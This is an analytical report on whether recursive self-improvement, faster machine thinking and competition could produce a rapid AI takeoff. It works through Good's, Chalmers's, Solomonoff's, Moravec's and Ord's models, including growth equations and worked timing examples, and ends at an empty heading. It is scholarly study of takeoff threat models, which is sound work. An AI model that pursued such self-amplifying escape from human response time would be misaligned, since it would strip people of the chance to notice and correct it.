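# Whether self-improvement, faster thinking and competition combine to produce a rapid AI takeoff

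## Rapid takeoff and the mechanisms said to cause it

Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Takeoff speed refers to how long this transition lasts, not to when human-level AI arrives. The length matters because governments, companies and everybody else need time to notice what a new system does and to respond. They would have that time in a takeoff lasting decades but not in one lasting a few weeks, when whoever runs the leading system at the start may be the only party whose decisions affect the outcome. People who expect a short takeoff usually rely on some combination of three ideas: machines will design smarter machines, machines will think faster than people do, and no company or country will dare to slow down while a rival continues.

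There is no agreed definition of how short a rapid takeoff must be. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), took "soon" to mean within decades, thought "within years" not unreasonable, and noted that some people would say days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, which collects about a dozen such definitions, notes that the economist Robin Hanson, a well-known opponent of the "hard takeoff" view, thinks AI could make the economy double within months but rejects the idea that one project would leave all the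 others behind. People can therefore disagree about "fast takeoff" while expecting similar timing.

Definitions of a takeoff's endpoint also differ. Bostrom sets it at an intellect vastly greater than that of all living people combined. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets it at a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. In this report, a takeoff is rapid if it takes months or a few years, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

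### Compute, training and running

A current AI system is a very large set of numbers. In training, computers repeatedly adjust those numbers using data until the system performs well. A single training run at the frontier can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Running the finished system, which engineers call inference, also takes computers, and it goes on all day in as many copies as the machines can hold. Researchers also need experiments, which are smaller runs that test whether an idea works before it is used in a large one. Training, experiments and inference all use computing power, or compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips can give more to one only by taking it from another.

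Even without an intelligence explosion, the inputs to AI have grown very fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, and that spending on hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade. Together, these have let the compute in the largest training runs grow roughly fourfold a year. Better algorithms add a further gain of about threefold a year by reaching the same performance with less compute. The three rates multiply to a little over tenfold a year, as if the stock of chips had grown that much. An AI-driven acceleration would have to be faster than this.

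AI systems can speed up AI development by helping to design better chips, but making the chips and building the data centres takes years. They can also improve the algorithms, training data and code. Developers can use these software improvements almost immediately, so Chan and colleagues concentrate on software.

### Smarter, faster, more numerous, and under pressure

The idea of smarter designers goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first ultraintelligent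 machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more probable than not that somebody would build one within the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge's essay *The coming technological singularity* quotes both remarks and objects that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

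Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises make it likely that a better machine is possible, but they give no reason to think that the tenth improvement will be as large as the first or take less time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) respond to Good's sentence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, arguing that an explosion need not follow if ideas get harder to find or if an input that the machines cannot supply slows the loop.

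Researchers now use "recursive self-improvement" for the loop in which AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems, whether or not progress speeds up as a result. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term broadly enough to include cases where humans still do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Ord's earliest example dates from 2016, when researchers used AI to find better methods of training neural networks. An intelligence explosion, by contrast, is a rapid rise in capability that happens because each generation of AI designs a more capable one.

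A program running on a chip that is twice as fast does the same thinking in half the time, without becoming more intelligent. But if the program designs chips, each faster chip speeds up the design of the next, so the design cycle keeps getting shorter. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. How far it can go depends on the generation time, which is the calendar time that one round of the loop takes.

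Another mechanism, often treated as part of speed, is copying. Once a developer has trained a system, it can run many copies. Genewein and colleagues list copying separately from processing speed among the advantages of digital minds, since a copy carries over the system's memories as well as its code. Chan and colleagues estimate how large a workforce this could provide. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of text that language models read and write. In one test of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, a human working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that frontier companies now employ. The estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million if the token count per working day is off by a factor of ten.

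The estimate assumes that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's and that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to running them, leaving none for customers. It also leaves open how useful so many researchers would be. Ten copies can do as much work as one system running ten times as fast, but only if the work can be divided among them. When each step depends on the result of the last, only speed helps. Having more researchers also may not make up for a lack of talent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it implausible that, in AI research, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one.

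Competition affects AI development through people's decisions. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* makes the usual argument that governments and corporations compete, so their engineers will keep designing smarter machines to outperform opponents. Automated research would itself be a large competitive advantage, as Chan and colleagues note, which gives each company a reason to hand its research over to AI before the others do. Fear of falling behind affects how much money and compute people commit and whether they stop to test what they have built, but it isn't a new way to improve an AI system. Competition can make a takeoff rapid only if the extra effort produces a lot of progress.

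### Distinct, but not independent

It is easy to confuse whether these mechanisms are logically distinct with whether they are causally independent. They are logically distinct if one could occur without the others, and causally independent if the strength of one does not affect the strength of another.

It is easy to show that these mechanisms are distinct. Chalmers does so for intelligence and speed, and similar examples separate the others. A system might design a more intelligent successor that runs more slowly. A developer might run a million copies of a system that never improves. A monopolist could automate all its research without any competition. Two rivals could also race for years using human researchers and placing ever larger orders for chips.

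Causal independence is much less plausible. A smarter system may find a way to run on half the compute, and its developer can then use the freed compute to run more copies or faster ones. But the copies would slow one another down, because 20 million researchers would have to share the chips for experiments that a few thousand share now. Self-improvement also affects competition. Ord points out that it would widen the capability gap between a leading system and one a few months behind, so a lead of the same length would be a bigger advantage.

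*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) has a model simple enough to show how much such interactions can matter. It follows AI from the point where it automates coding to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Call progress along that road $F$, from 0 to 1. The pace of progress is

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

where $K$ is the developer's total compute, $x$ is the share of it that goes to capability research, and $\phi(F)$ is the productivity that AI of level $F$ gives to that research. The paper sets $\varepsilon$ at one half, so that four times the research compute only doubles the pace. It has $\phi$ rise tenfold over the course of the takeoff, while growth in compute doubles research capacity every year. The whole passage then takes 18 months, about 15 for the first half and 3 for the second.

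Solving the same equation with one or both factors held at their starting values shows how much each contributes. If compute is fixed and only better AI speeds up the research, the takeoff lasts about 32 months. If research productivity is fixed and only compute grows, it lasts about 30 months. It lasts 81 months with both fixed and about 18 months with both increasing. These results depend on assumed numbers, especially the tenfold gain.

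Rivalry can enter this model through $x$, the share of compute that a developer gives to capability research. This share starts at 50 per cent; most of the rest serves customers, and 5 per cent goes to safety research. A developer that feared its rivals enough to give everything to capability research would double its research compute and so raise the pace by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 41 per cent. That gain is modest, given that the company would have to stop serving its customers. Rivalry could do more only if it led investors to buy more chips.

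### Four shapes of growth

Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about the shape of the growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount at each step. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor at each step, so its percentage rate stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. Singular growth is an extreme kind of super-exponential growth that would reach infinity at a finite date if the model continued to hold.

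| Shape | Example | Growth at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 100%, 50%, 33%, 25% |
| Exponential | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 100% every time |
| Super-exponential, not singular | 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536 | 100%, 300%, 1,500%, 25,500% |
| Singular | 3, 4, 6, 12, then no finite number | 33%, 50%, 100%, then infinite |

The singular series is 12 divided by 4, 3, 2, 1 and finally 0. It grows more slowly than the exponential series at first, and it looks harmless for several steps.

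Many models of takeoff use the equation $dA/dt = kA^p$, where $A$ is the capability of AI, $k$ is a constant, and $p$ says how strongly present capability feeds into further improvement. If $p$ is 0, growth is linear. If $p$ is 1, growth is exponential. Anything above 1, even 1.01, makes it singular, so the equation has no room for the third row of the table. Ord shows that this is an accident of the formula. Write the rate of improvement more generally as $f(A)$. The time needed to climb from a starting level $A_0$ to infinity is then

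$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

and growth is singular only if that time is finite. For $f(A) = A\log A$ it is not. Capability outruns every exponential and yet stays finite at every date.

Ord doubts that anybody in the field takes the infinity literally, and Chan and colleagues treat it as the point where their own model breaks down, since some problems have to be solved in order and hardware can only run so fast. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recalls a cautionary precedent from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a singular curve to two thousand years of world population and dated the infinity to Friday, 13 November 2026, which has now passed. Still, a curve of this kind may describe a process well for a while before growth levels off, and if it levels off late enough, capability could increase enormously in a short time.

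### What authors mean by "singularity" and "intelligence explosion"

Chalmers found three senses of "singularity" in use. In the loose sense, technological change keeps accelerating, with consequences nobody can predict. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers prefers a middle sense, the recursive process that Good described, whether or not anything becomes infinite. "Singular growth" is a less ambiguous term for the mathematical idea.

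The meaning of "intelligence explosion" varies in much the same way. Chalmers uses it for the recursive process. Chan and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up with no growth in human labour or compute.

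Suppose AI takes over research at one company. With the same staff and chips, progress accelerates until it is ten times as fast, stays at that speed for two years, and then levels off. Chan and colleagues would call this an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues would not, though they would count the early part as a self-sustaining acceleration. For Chalmers, the answer would depend on whether each system had designed a more intelligent successor. If the systems had only become cheaper to run, so that the company could run more of them, Ord would call it a "labour explosion" and say that nobody had yet modelled an intelligence explosion.

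## Chalmers's argument that smarter machines will build smarter machines

Good's inference is a single sentence, which makes it hard to say where it might fail. In 2010 Chalmers rewrote it as a numbered argument, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published 26 commentaries and a reply. Chalmers counted about fifteen as at least sympathetic and about seven as rejecting the idea outright, though only three of those seven discussed the premises in any detail.

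### Three premises

Chalmers starts with three levels of ability. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The premises are then:

1. Before long, people will create AI.
2. AI+ will follow soon after AI.
3. AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

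Chalmers calls his three premises equivalence, extension and amplification, and together they entail AI++. "Before long" means within centuries. "Soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be sound even if the takeoff from AI through AI+ to AI++ took half a century. A claim that the takeoff will take only months or a few years needs further argument.

Each premise also has the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision not to create them could be a defeater. Chalmers avoids defining a defeater as anything that prevents superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion nearly trivial.

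The equivalence premise only gets the takeoff started. Chalmers supports it first by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to emulate in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the evolutionary argument. Any creature able to ask how easily intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet, however rare it is elsewhere, so the human case is poor evidence that the job is easy. Chalmers accepted enough of this to give evolution a secondary role. Other commentators feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. He answered that designers could build these in, and that the whole argument could be restated in terms of understanding instead of intelligence.

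Chalmers bases the extension premise on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because people can't have more intelligent children by getting better at sex. Brain emulation is not obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning is a better prospect, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Emulation might still help indirectly, because even before any machine surpassed the best human, emulated brains on fast hardware or in large clusters might find a better method sooner than people would.

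The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected to the extension premise. According to Awret's *Introduction* to the symposium (2012), he doubted that any of the proposed methods was extendible and thought hardware breakthroughs too discontinuous and unpredictable to rely on. Chalmers replied that the premise requires only a small improvement, enough to surpass the most intelligent human. He did not expect one method to lead all the way to AI++, because smarter systems would keep finding better ones. This answers McDermott's objection, but reaching AI++ still depends on smarter systems being good enough at finding better methods.

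### The induction and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers argues for the amplification premise by induction, reasoning from each step to the next. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator, which may be a human, AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is $\delta$, and one system is "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least $\delta$. If every system creates a significantly more intelligent successor, there will be an AI₂, an AI₃ and so on, and enough steps of at least $\delta$ will add up to AI++.

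Chalmers says the most crucial assumption in his argument is that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can design something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have designed. Since the creator could design the system itself, the system must be able to design something more intelligent than itself by at least $\delta$. He calls this assumption a proportionality thesis, meaning that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

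McDermott objected that ever smaller increases can converge on a limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Chalmers replied that the definitions exclude this because every step must be at least $\delta$. That is logically correct, but it doesn't show that the machines could take such steps. McDermott's objection can still be raised as a doubt about the proportionality thesis, as Chalmers went on to acknowledge.

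The thesis also depends on how intelligence is measured. Suppose successive machines score 100, 110, 121 and so on, a gain of 10% each time. If we take the base-10 logarithm of each score, the same machines get 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The gain is about 2% at first and falls to about 1% by the time the original score has risen a hundredfold, which only doubles the logarithm. The machines therefore satisfy the thesis on the original scale but show diminishing returns on the logarithmic one. Chalmers recognizes the problem and accepts only measures that agree well enough with intuition, so that a hundredfold rise, for example, would really count as superintelligence. He does not supply such a measure, so a phrase like "10% more intelligent" has only an intuitive meaning in what follows.

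Chalmers points out that the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, which must be able to keep producing better systems of the same type for as many generations as it takes to reach AI++, perhaps a hundred. An opponent therefore has to show that returns diminish before the machines are far beyond human level, not just that they diminish eventually.

### A version without intelligence

Some people deny that intelligence is a single thing, or that we can compare a person's intelligence with a machine's. Chalmers gives them a second version of the argument, which replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G is an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and H is one that people care about for its own sake, such as some kind of scientific reasoning.

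To make this precise, let $G(x)$ be the amount of G that system $x$ has and $G'(x)$ the largest amount that $x$ could build into another system. G is self-amplifying if people can build a system with more G than they have, and if from then on a system with more G than another also has a $G'$ that is higher by at least the same ratio. If the first machine has $\delta$ times as much G as its makers, where $\delta$ is now a ratio and no longer a difference, the second can have at least $\delta^2$ times as much. Machine number $n$ can have at least

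$$G_n \ge \delta^{\,n} G_0$$

so that G grows at least exponentially with the number of generations. The formula says nothing about how many years that takes.

H then has to rise as G rises. Chalmers requires only what he calls loose tracking, which means that raising G far enough will always bring H above any given level. But loose tracking could add a lot of time. In one of his illustrations, a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G. If each generation adds 10% to G, G takes 49 generations to rise a hundredfold and 73 to rise a thousandfold.

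This version is easier to apply to actual AI development than the original, because G can be skill at AI research, which researchers can test more directly than general intelligence. It also allows the loop to begin early, as Chalmers notes, with a system that is well below human level overall but good enough at improving itself or designing other systems. In that case, though, much of the improvement would come before the takeoff.

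Correlation obstacles, as Chalmers calls them, arise if G explodes and H does not follow. For example, programming ability might increase greatly without bringing much skill at making peace or war. Chalmers finds it more plausible that science would follow than that happiness would. He also argues that a brilliant designer need not have an ability itself if it can design other systems that have it. *The Singularity, Again* describes a discussion in which the philosopher Ned Block suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that would not explode. If Block is right, machines could get far better at designing machines while other abilities improved only as someone or something found each trick separately. Chalmers treats the extent of the correlation as an open question, and the argument gives no reason to expect every ability to improve at the same pace.

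### The size of the steps and the time they take

Although Chalmers treats the intelligence explosion and the speed explosion as logically independent, his case for a quick climb to AI++ relies on speed. His induction uses the proportionality thesis to reach AI++, but like the formula for G, it counts generations without specifying how long each one takes. To argue that AI++ will come "soon after" AI+, he adds the premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the brain, so each later step should take much less time than the step from humans to AI+.

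An example in Chalmers's paper shows how much speed contributes. Suppose that a machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent. At that rate, a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations. If the machines always work at the same speed, this takes 98 years, even though the proportionality thesis holds throughout. But Chalmers also assumes, drawing on Solomonoff's speed argument, that each successor is twice as fast as the machine that designed it. The generations then last two years, one year, six months and so on, and all 49 take slightly less than four years.

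The table compares these results with two other cases, one where the gain itself grows by a tenth each generation and one where it halves. In the middle column, speed can double only five times.

| Gain in each generation | Speed stays the same | Speed doubles five times, then stops | Speed doubles every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 11%, 12.1%, ... | 40 years | 4.8 years | under 4 years |
| 10%, 10%, 10%, ... | 98 years | 6.6 years | under 4 years |
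| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, ... | never | never | never |

*Time to a hundredfold gain in intelligence, if the first generation takes two years.*

The column on the right cannot be literally true. The forty-ninth generation would last about a fifth of a microsecond, and Chalmers grants that physics forbids endless doubling. But a rapid takeoff needs only a few doublings. Five make the machines 32 times as fast, which is enough to cut 98 years to less than seven. If the machines instead think ten times as fast as people from the start and stay at that speed, the 49 generations take just under ten years. At a hundred times human speed, they take about one. The hardware premise requires no more than a fixed speed advantage of this kind, so Chalmers's argument for "soon after" does not depend on a speed explosion.

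In the bottom row, where the gains halve each time, intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, and faster machines only reach that level sooner. In this example, then, speed can turn a slow intelligence explosion into a rapid one, but it cannot start one where the proportionality thesis fails. Strong returns alone don't produce a rapid takeoff either, since at constant speed the hundredfold rise takes 40 years even when each gain is larger than the last.

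Chalmers and Robin Hanson also disagreed about timing. Hanson found the conclusion too weak to be interesting because ordinary growth would get there anyway. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture keeps developing. Chalmers replied that three centuries of this would add some 90 IQ points, enough for AI+ at best. With this reply, the argument is no longer trivial, but only because it now depends on when the gains arrive, which the induction does not establish.

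### Whether returns diminish

Chalmers uses the term "structural obstacle" for anything that would prevent an ability from amplifying itself. One possible obstacle is that humans are already near the upper limit of intelligence. Another is that they are too limited to create anything smarter than themselves. He considers the most serious obstacle to be that the improvements might shrink from one generation to the next, as in the bottom row of the table.

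Chalmers has a good reply to the idea that intelligence has an upper limit near human level. Evolution had no reason to stop close to the maximum, so it would be surprising if it had. In a later discussion, Edge's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, he described the hundred billion or so human minds so far as "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue for a limit, saying that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers answered that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so intelligence far greater than Einstein's could be possible within it.

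Better designs may be hard to reach even if the space of possible minds is large. A designer who only makes small improvements may reach a point where every small change makes things worse, though much better designs exist elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because the space has so many dimensions and therefore so many paths. He adds that intelligent designers, unlike evolution, can do what he calls hill-leaping, which means seeing a promising region some distance away and going straight to it. But being able to leap to a better design now and then does not mean that designers can find a large enough improvement in every generation.

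Chalmers offers little positive evidence for the proportionality thesis. He compares Alan Turing with an average person and observes that a relatively small difference in design capacity allowed Turing to design a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. From this he suggests that a 10% increase in intelligence might well produce an increase of more than 10% in the next generation. The comparison shows that a small advantage in ability can have a large effect on what somebody designs, but not that the effect repeats. The thesis requires designers to keep producing better designers, and Turing's computer, though a great invention, was not a better designer than Turing. The philosopher David Thorstad objects on similar grounds that evidence of this kind is local, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper.

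In his reply, Chalmers repeats a test of the reasoning proposed by a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. Define a superteacher as somebody who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of those activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anybody believes this. The argument has the same form as Good's, so if it fails for teaching but works for machines, the reason must be a factual difference between the two. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the capacity of the human brain would limit the gains in any case. AI designers can change a system's architecture and give it more hardware, which no teacher can do for a pupil. That removes one limit on the machines, but it does not show that a 10% better designer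 would produce a machine that is 10% better at designing.

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander came closest to attacking the proportionality thesis directly. Awret reports that Aleksander thought designing a machine that can design as well as its maker is much harder than Chalmers imagines, and that more intelligence may bring diminishing returns in design capacity. Aleksander also held that designing something smarter than a human would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers rebutted this last point by noting that machine learning and artificial evolution can produce abilities that their designers do not understand. He left the point about diminishing returns largely unanswered. He wrote that it was a "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis, and that the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

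Chalmers has another defence, which relies more on speed and copying. Even if returns diminish, he argues, a limited increase in intelligence combined with a large increase in speed would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. In his reply, he goes further and imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. He places it as far above humans as humans are above dogs, or even mice. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so this would take hundreds of human-level minds, each thinking about 158 million times as fast as a person. But the Manhattan Project also had to build reactors and separation plants, and faster thinking could not have greatly shortened physical steps such as waiting for concrete to set.

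It is doubtful that this being would be superintelligent. Chalmers originally stipulated that speed alone does not count as intelligence. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is stricter. In *Satori Before Singularity* (2012), he refuses to call a system AI+ if one could get it just by making human-level AI faster, larger or more numerous. Marcus Hutter, however, observed that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw, and Chalmers agreed. Although the label matters little to a government trying to keep up with such a machine, it matters to the argument, because a takeoff that rests on speed and copying alone does not depend on the proportionality thesis and gets no support from the induction.

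### Defeaters and the part played by rivalry

Even if G amplifies itself and the abilities people care about increase with it, an intelligence explosion may not happen, because the systems may not use their capacities. Chalmers considers this the most serious kind of obstacle. He calls the causes defeaters and divides them into situational ones, such as disasters and shortages, and motivational ones, in which humans or machines either choose not to build more intelligent successors or stop others from doing so.

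Shortages are hard to place in this classification. Chalmers concedes in a note that a lack of resources can count either as a defeater or as a sign that the system never had the capacity, and says that this makes little difference to his purposes. If AI research slows because there are too few chips for experiments, a supporter of the argument can call the shortage a defeater and keep the proportionality thesis, while an opponent can cite it as a case of diminishing returns. Research slows by the same amount either way, and that makes a large difference to the speed of a takeoff. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum for lack of resources such as energy, but he expects the energy supply to last for many generations of AI+. He may be right, but a supply that is large enough in total can still arrive too slowly to sustain a rapid takeoff.

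Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, though he finds it far from obvious that there will be any defeaters at all. People may turn against the project as it gets closer, and governments may forbid it. AI+ systems may decline to create successors, either because people designed them that way or because they see that it is not in their interests. Chalmers accepts that a single AI+ with a strong desire to build better AI would be enough to restart the process if it comes first. If it comes later, existing AI+ systems may be able to control it.

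Shanahan describes an unusual reason why a machine might not build a successor. He attributes humans' sense of being separate selves, and their worry about their own survival, to their biological heritage. An AI without that heritage might enter what he calls a post-reflective condition, in which such questions no longer concern it, somewhat like enlightenment as Zen Buddhists describe it. There would then be no reason to expect it to reproduce or modify itself, and the explosion would end at AI+. Shanahan does not predict this, and he notes that AI++ might arrive before any machine entered the condition. The argument also requires that every capable machine lose interest, or that the people running the machines accept their refusal. A company that wanted a successor could presumably keep training systems until one cooperated.

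Awret reports that the writer Pamela McCorduck, like McDermott, thought structural obstacles likelier than motivational ones. Chalmers's own remark that the success of his arguments may depend largely on the proportionality thesis lends some support to their view, and is in slight tension with his earlier verdict. The two positions are compatible, since one can think an obstacle unlikely and still think the argument depends on its absence. But the evidence he offers on the proportionality thesis is too weak to justify much confidence either way.

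Chalmers gives rivalry as a reason why motivational defeaters may fail. In a footnote, he describes a discussion with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy about whether the US government might prevent the creation of AI or AI+ because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, since prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. He adds that one might expect an arms race once governments understood the stakes. He similarly suggests that if competition for money, prestige or military power drives development, developers may tend to ignore any safety constraint that slows them down or makes their systems less useful.

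The West Point discussion is weak evidence of what governments would do, because it records the opinion of one group in one country at a time when the question was hypothetical. The group considered only whether the United States would hold back alone, not what would happen if the rival agreed to hold back too and each side could check on the other.

In *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel explored enforcing restraint by building a mildly superhuman system with powers of surveillance, to prevent a singularity or at least delay it until people understood it better. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration, but argued that a system built to police others is harder to make than an ordinary system of equal intelligence, so by the time it was ready there would probably be something smarter for it to police. A project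 with far more resources than any competitor might avoid this problem, but he doubted that people could coordinate on such a scale, and a single breakaway project could defeat the plan.

A temporary delay hardly matters for Chalmers's conclusion, because ten years is little in a forecast measured in centuries, but it can matter a great deal for takeoff speed. In the earlier example, machines become 10% more intelligent and twice as fast with each generation. Suppose people insist on testing every machine for six months before it may design the next. The 48 tests between the first machine and the forty-ninth would add 24 years however fast the machines think, so the hundredfold gain would take nearly 28 years instead of four. A rival who doesn't test would give people a strong reason to shorten or drop the tests, and the faster the machines are, the larger the share of the total time that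 dropping them would save.

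## Faster thinking and the time each generation takes: Solomonoff and Ord

Chalmers could conclude that a long series of improvements would happen quickly only because he assumed that the machines would think fast. He drew on an older argument about speed, which in its simplest form requires no gain in intelligence.

### Infinitely many cycles in four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, put the argument into a few lines in a message to the Extropians mailing list. Computer power doubles every two years, a trend known as Moore's law. Suppose that programs running on those computers take over the work of designing them and at first do it as fast as people. Each doubling then takes two years of the programs' own time. But each doubling makes the programs twice as fast, so the calendar time halves from one cycle to the next, as in Chalmers's example:

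$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The first ten, which make the machines about a thousand times as fast, take all but the last day and a half. The eleventh takes about 17 hours, and in that time somebody has to design, manufacture and install a new chip.

Robin Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power is not smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two *subjective* years. The second objection is more serious, because faster programs finish the design work sooner but a silicon wafer still spends just as long in the factory. Yudkowsky's sum therefore holds only if every part of the cycle speeds up along with the designers.

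The original model was slightly different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted machine researchers instead of measuring how fast they think. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and $R$ the yearly spending on machine researchers, scaled so that $R = 1$ would buy the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Then

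$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = ac$$

The left-hand equation describes the purchase of new researchers. The right-hand one makes the rate at which computing gets cheaper proportional to the number of researchers, and Solomonoff set $a$ at about 0.173, so that human researchers alone would halve the cost every four years. Together the equations give

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{a}{2}\,(c^2 - 1) + R$$

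The squared term takes $c$ to infinity at a finite date for any positive spending. Solomonoff put that date about 4.6 years away if $R$ is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21.5 years if it is 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of a hundred makes the wait less than five times as long, because the feedback eventually contributes more to growth than the spending does.

Solomonoff thought the budget in the 11-year case was realistic. It was ten million dollars a year, at a time when ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain cost 100 million. He did not take the infinity literally, but he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He also recognized that the equations leave out the reason computing had kept getting cheaper, which was that engineers replaced vacuum tubes with transistors and transistors with integrated circuits. He had only "a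 faith based on performance of the past" that undiscovered technologies would continue the series.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec examined how much the result depends on such generous assumptions. He started with computers whose speed rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge and which add to that stock at a rate proportional to their speed. He then weakened the link between knowledge and speed. Growth still became infinite in a finite time when speed rose only as the square of knowledge, but it was exponential when speed rose in proportion to knowledge.

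The same boundary appears if we count generations. If the first cycle takes two years and the $n$-th generation is $n^2$ times as fast as the first, the cycles last 2 years, 6 months, about 2.7 months and so on, and together they take about 3.3 years. If the $n$-th generation is only $n$ times as fast, the cycles still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit. A hundred generations take about 10 years and a thousand take about 15. Infinitely many cycles can therefore fit into a few years even if speed doesn't double each generation, but steady improvement is not always enough.

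Four years later, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, calculated how long a quantity takes to become infinite if it grows in proportion to a power of its present level. It takes one unit of time with an exponent of 2 and 100 units with an exponent of 1.01. Bringing the exponent closer to 1 delays the infinity but doesn't remove it. A model can therefore have a singularity that is too far away to be of practical interest.

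### What insiders and outsiders would notice

A speed explosion gets the same work done sooner, while in an intelligence explosion later machines would solve problems that earlier ones could not solve or would take absurdly long to solve. Hutter (2012) distinguished the two in *Can intelligence explode?* and compared what superintelligent participants and ordinary human observers might experience.

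A simple case shows why the two views differ. Suppose digital researchers live and work entirely in a simulated world, and their operators move the whole simulation to computers a thousand times as fast. The researchers notice no change in themselves or their world, since everything in it has sped up by the same factor. A project that took them a year still feels like a year. But if they look out at the physical world, it seems to have almost stopped. People outside receive a year's work about every nine hours, and soon they can't read it as fast as it arrives.

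This also puts Hanson's objection in terms of what the researchers experience. If they need a result from the physical world, such as a three-month computer run that they can't speed up, they wait 250 years of their own time for it. They may use those years to plan, but they can't learn the result sooner. The faster they think, the larger the share of their lives they spend waiting, and the less a further gain in speed helps.

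### Ord's theorem

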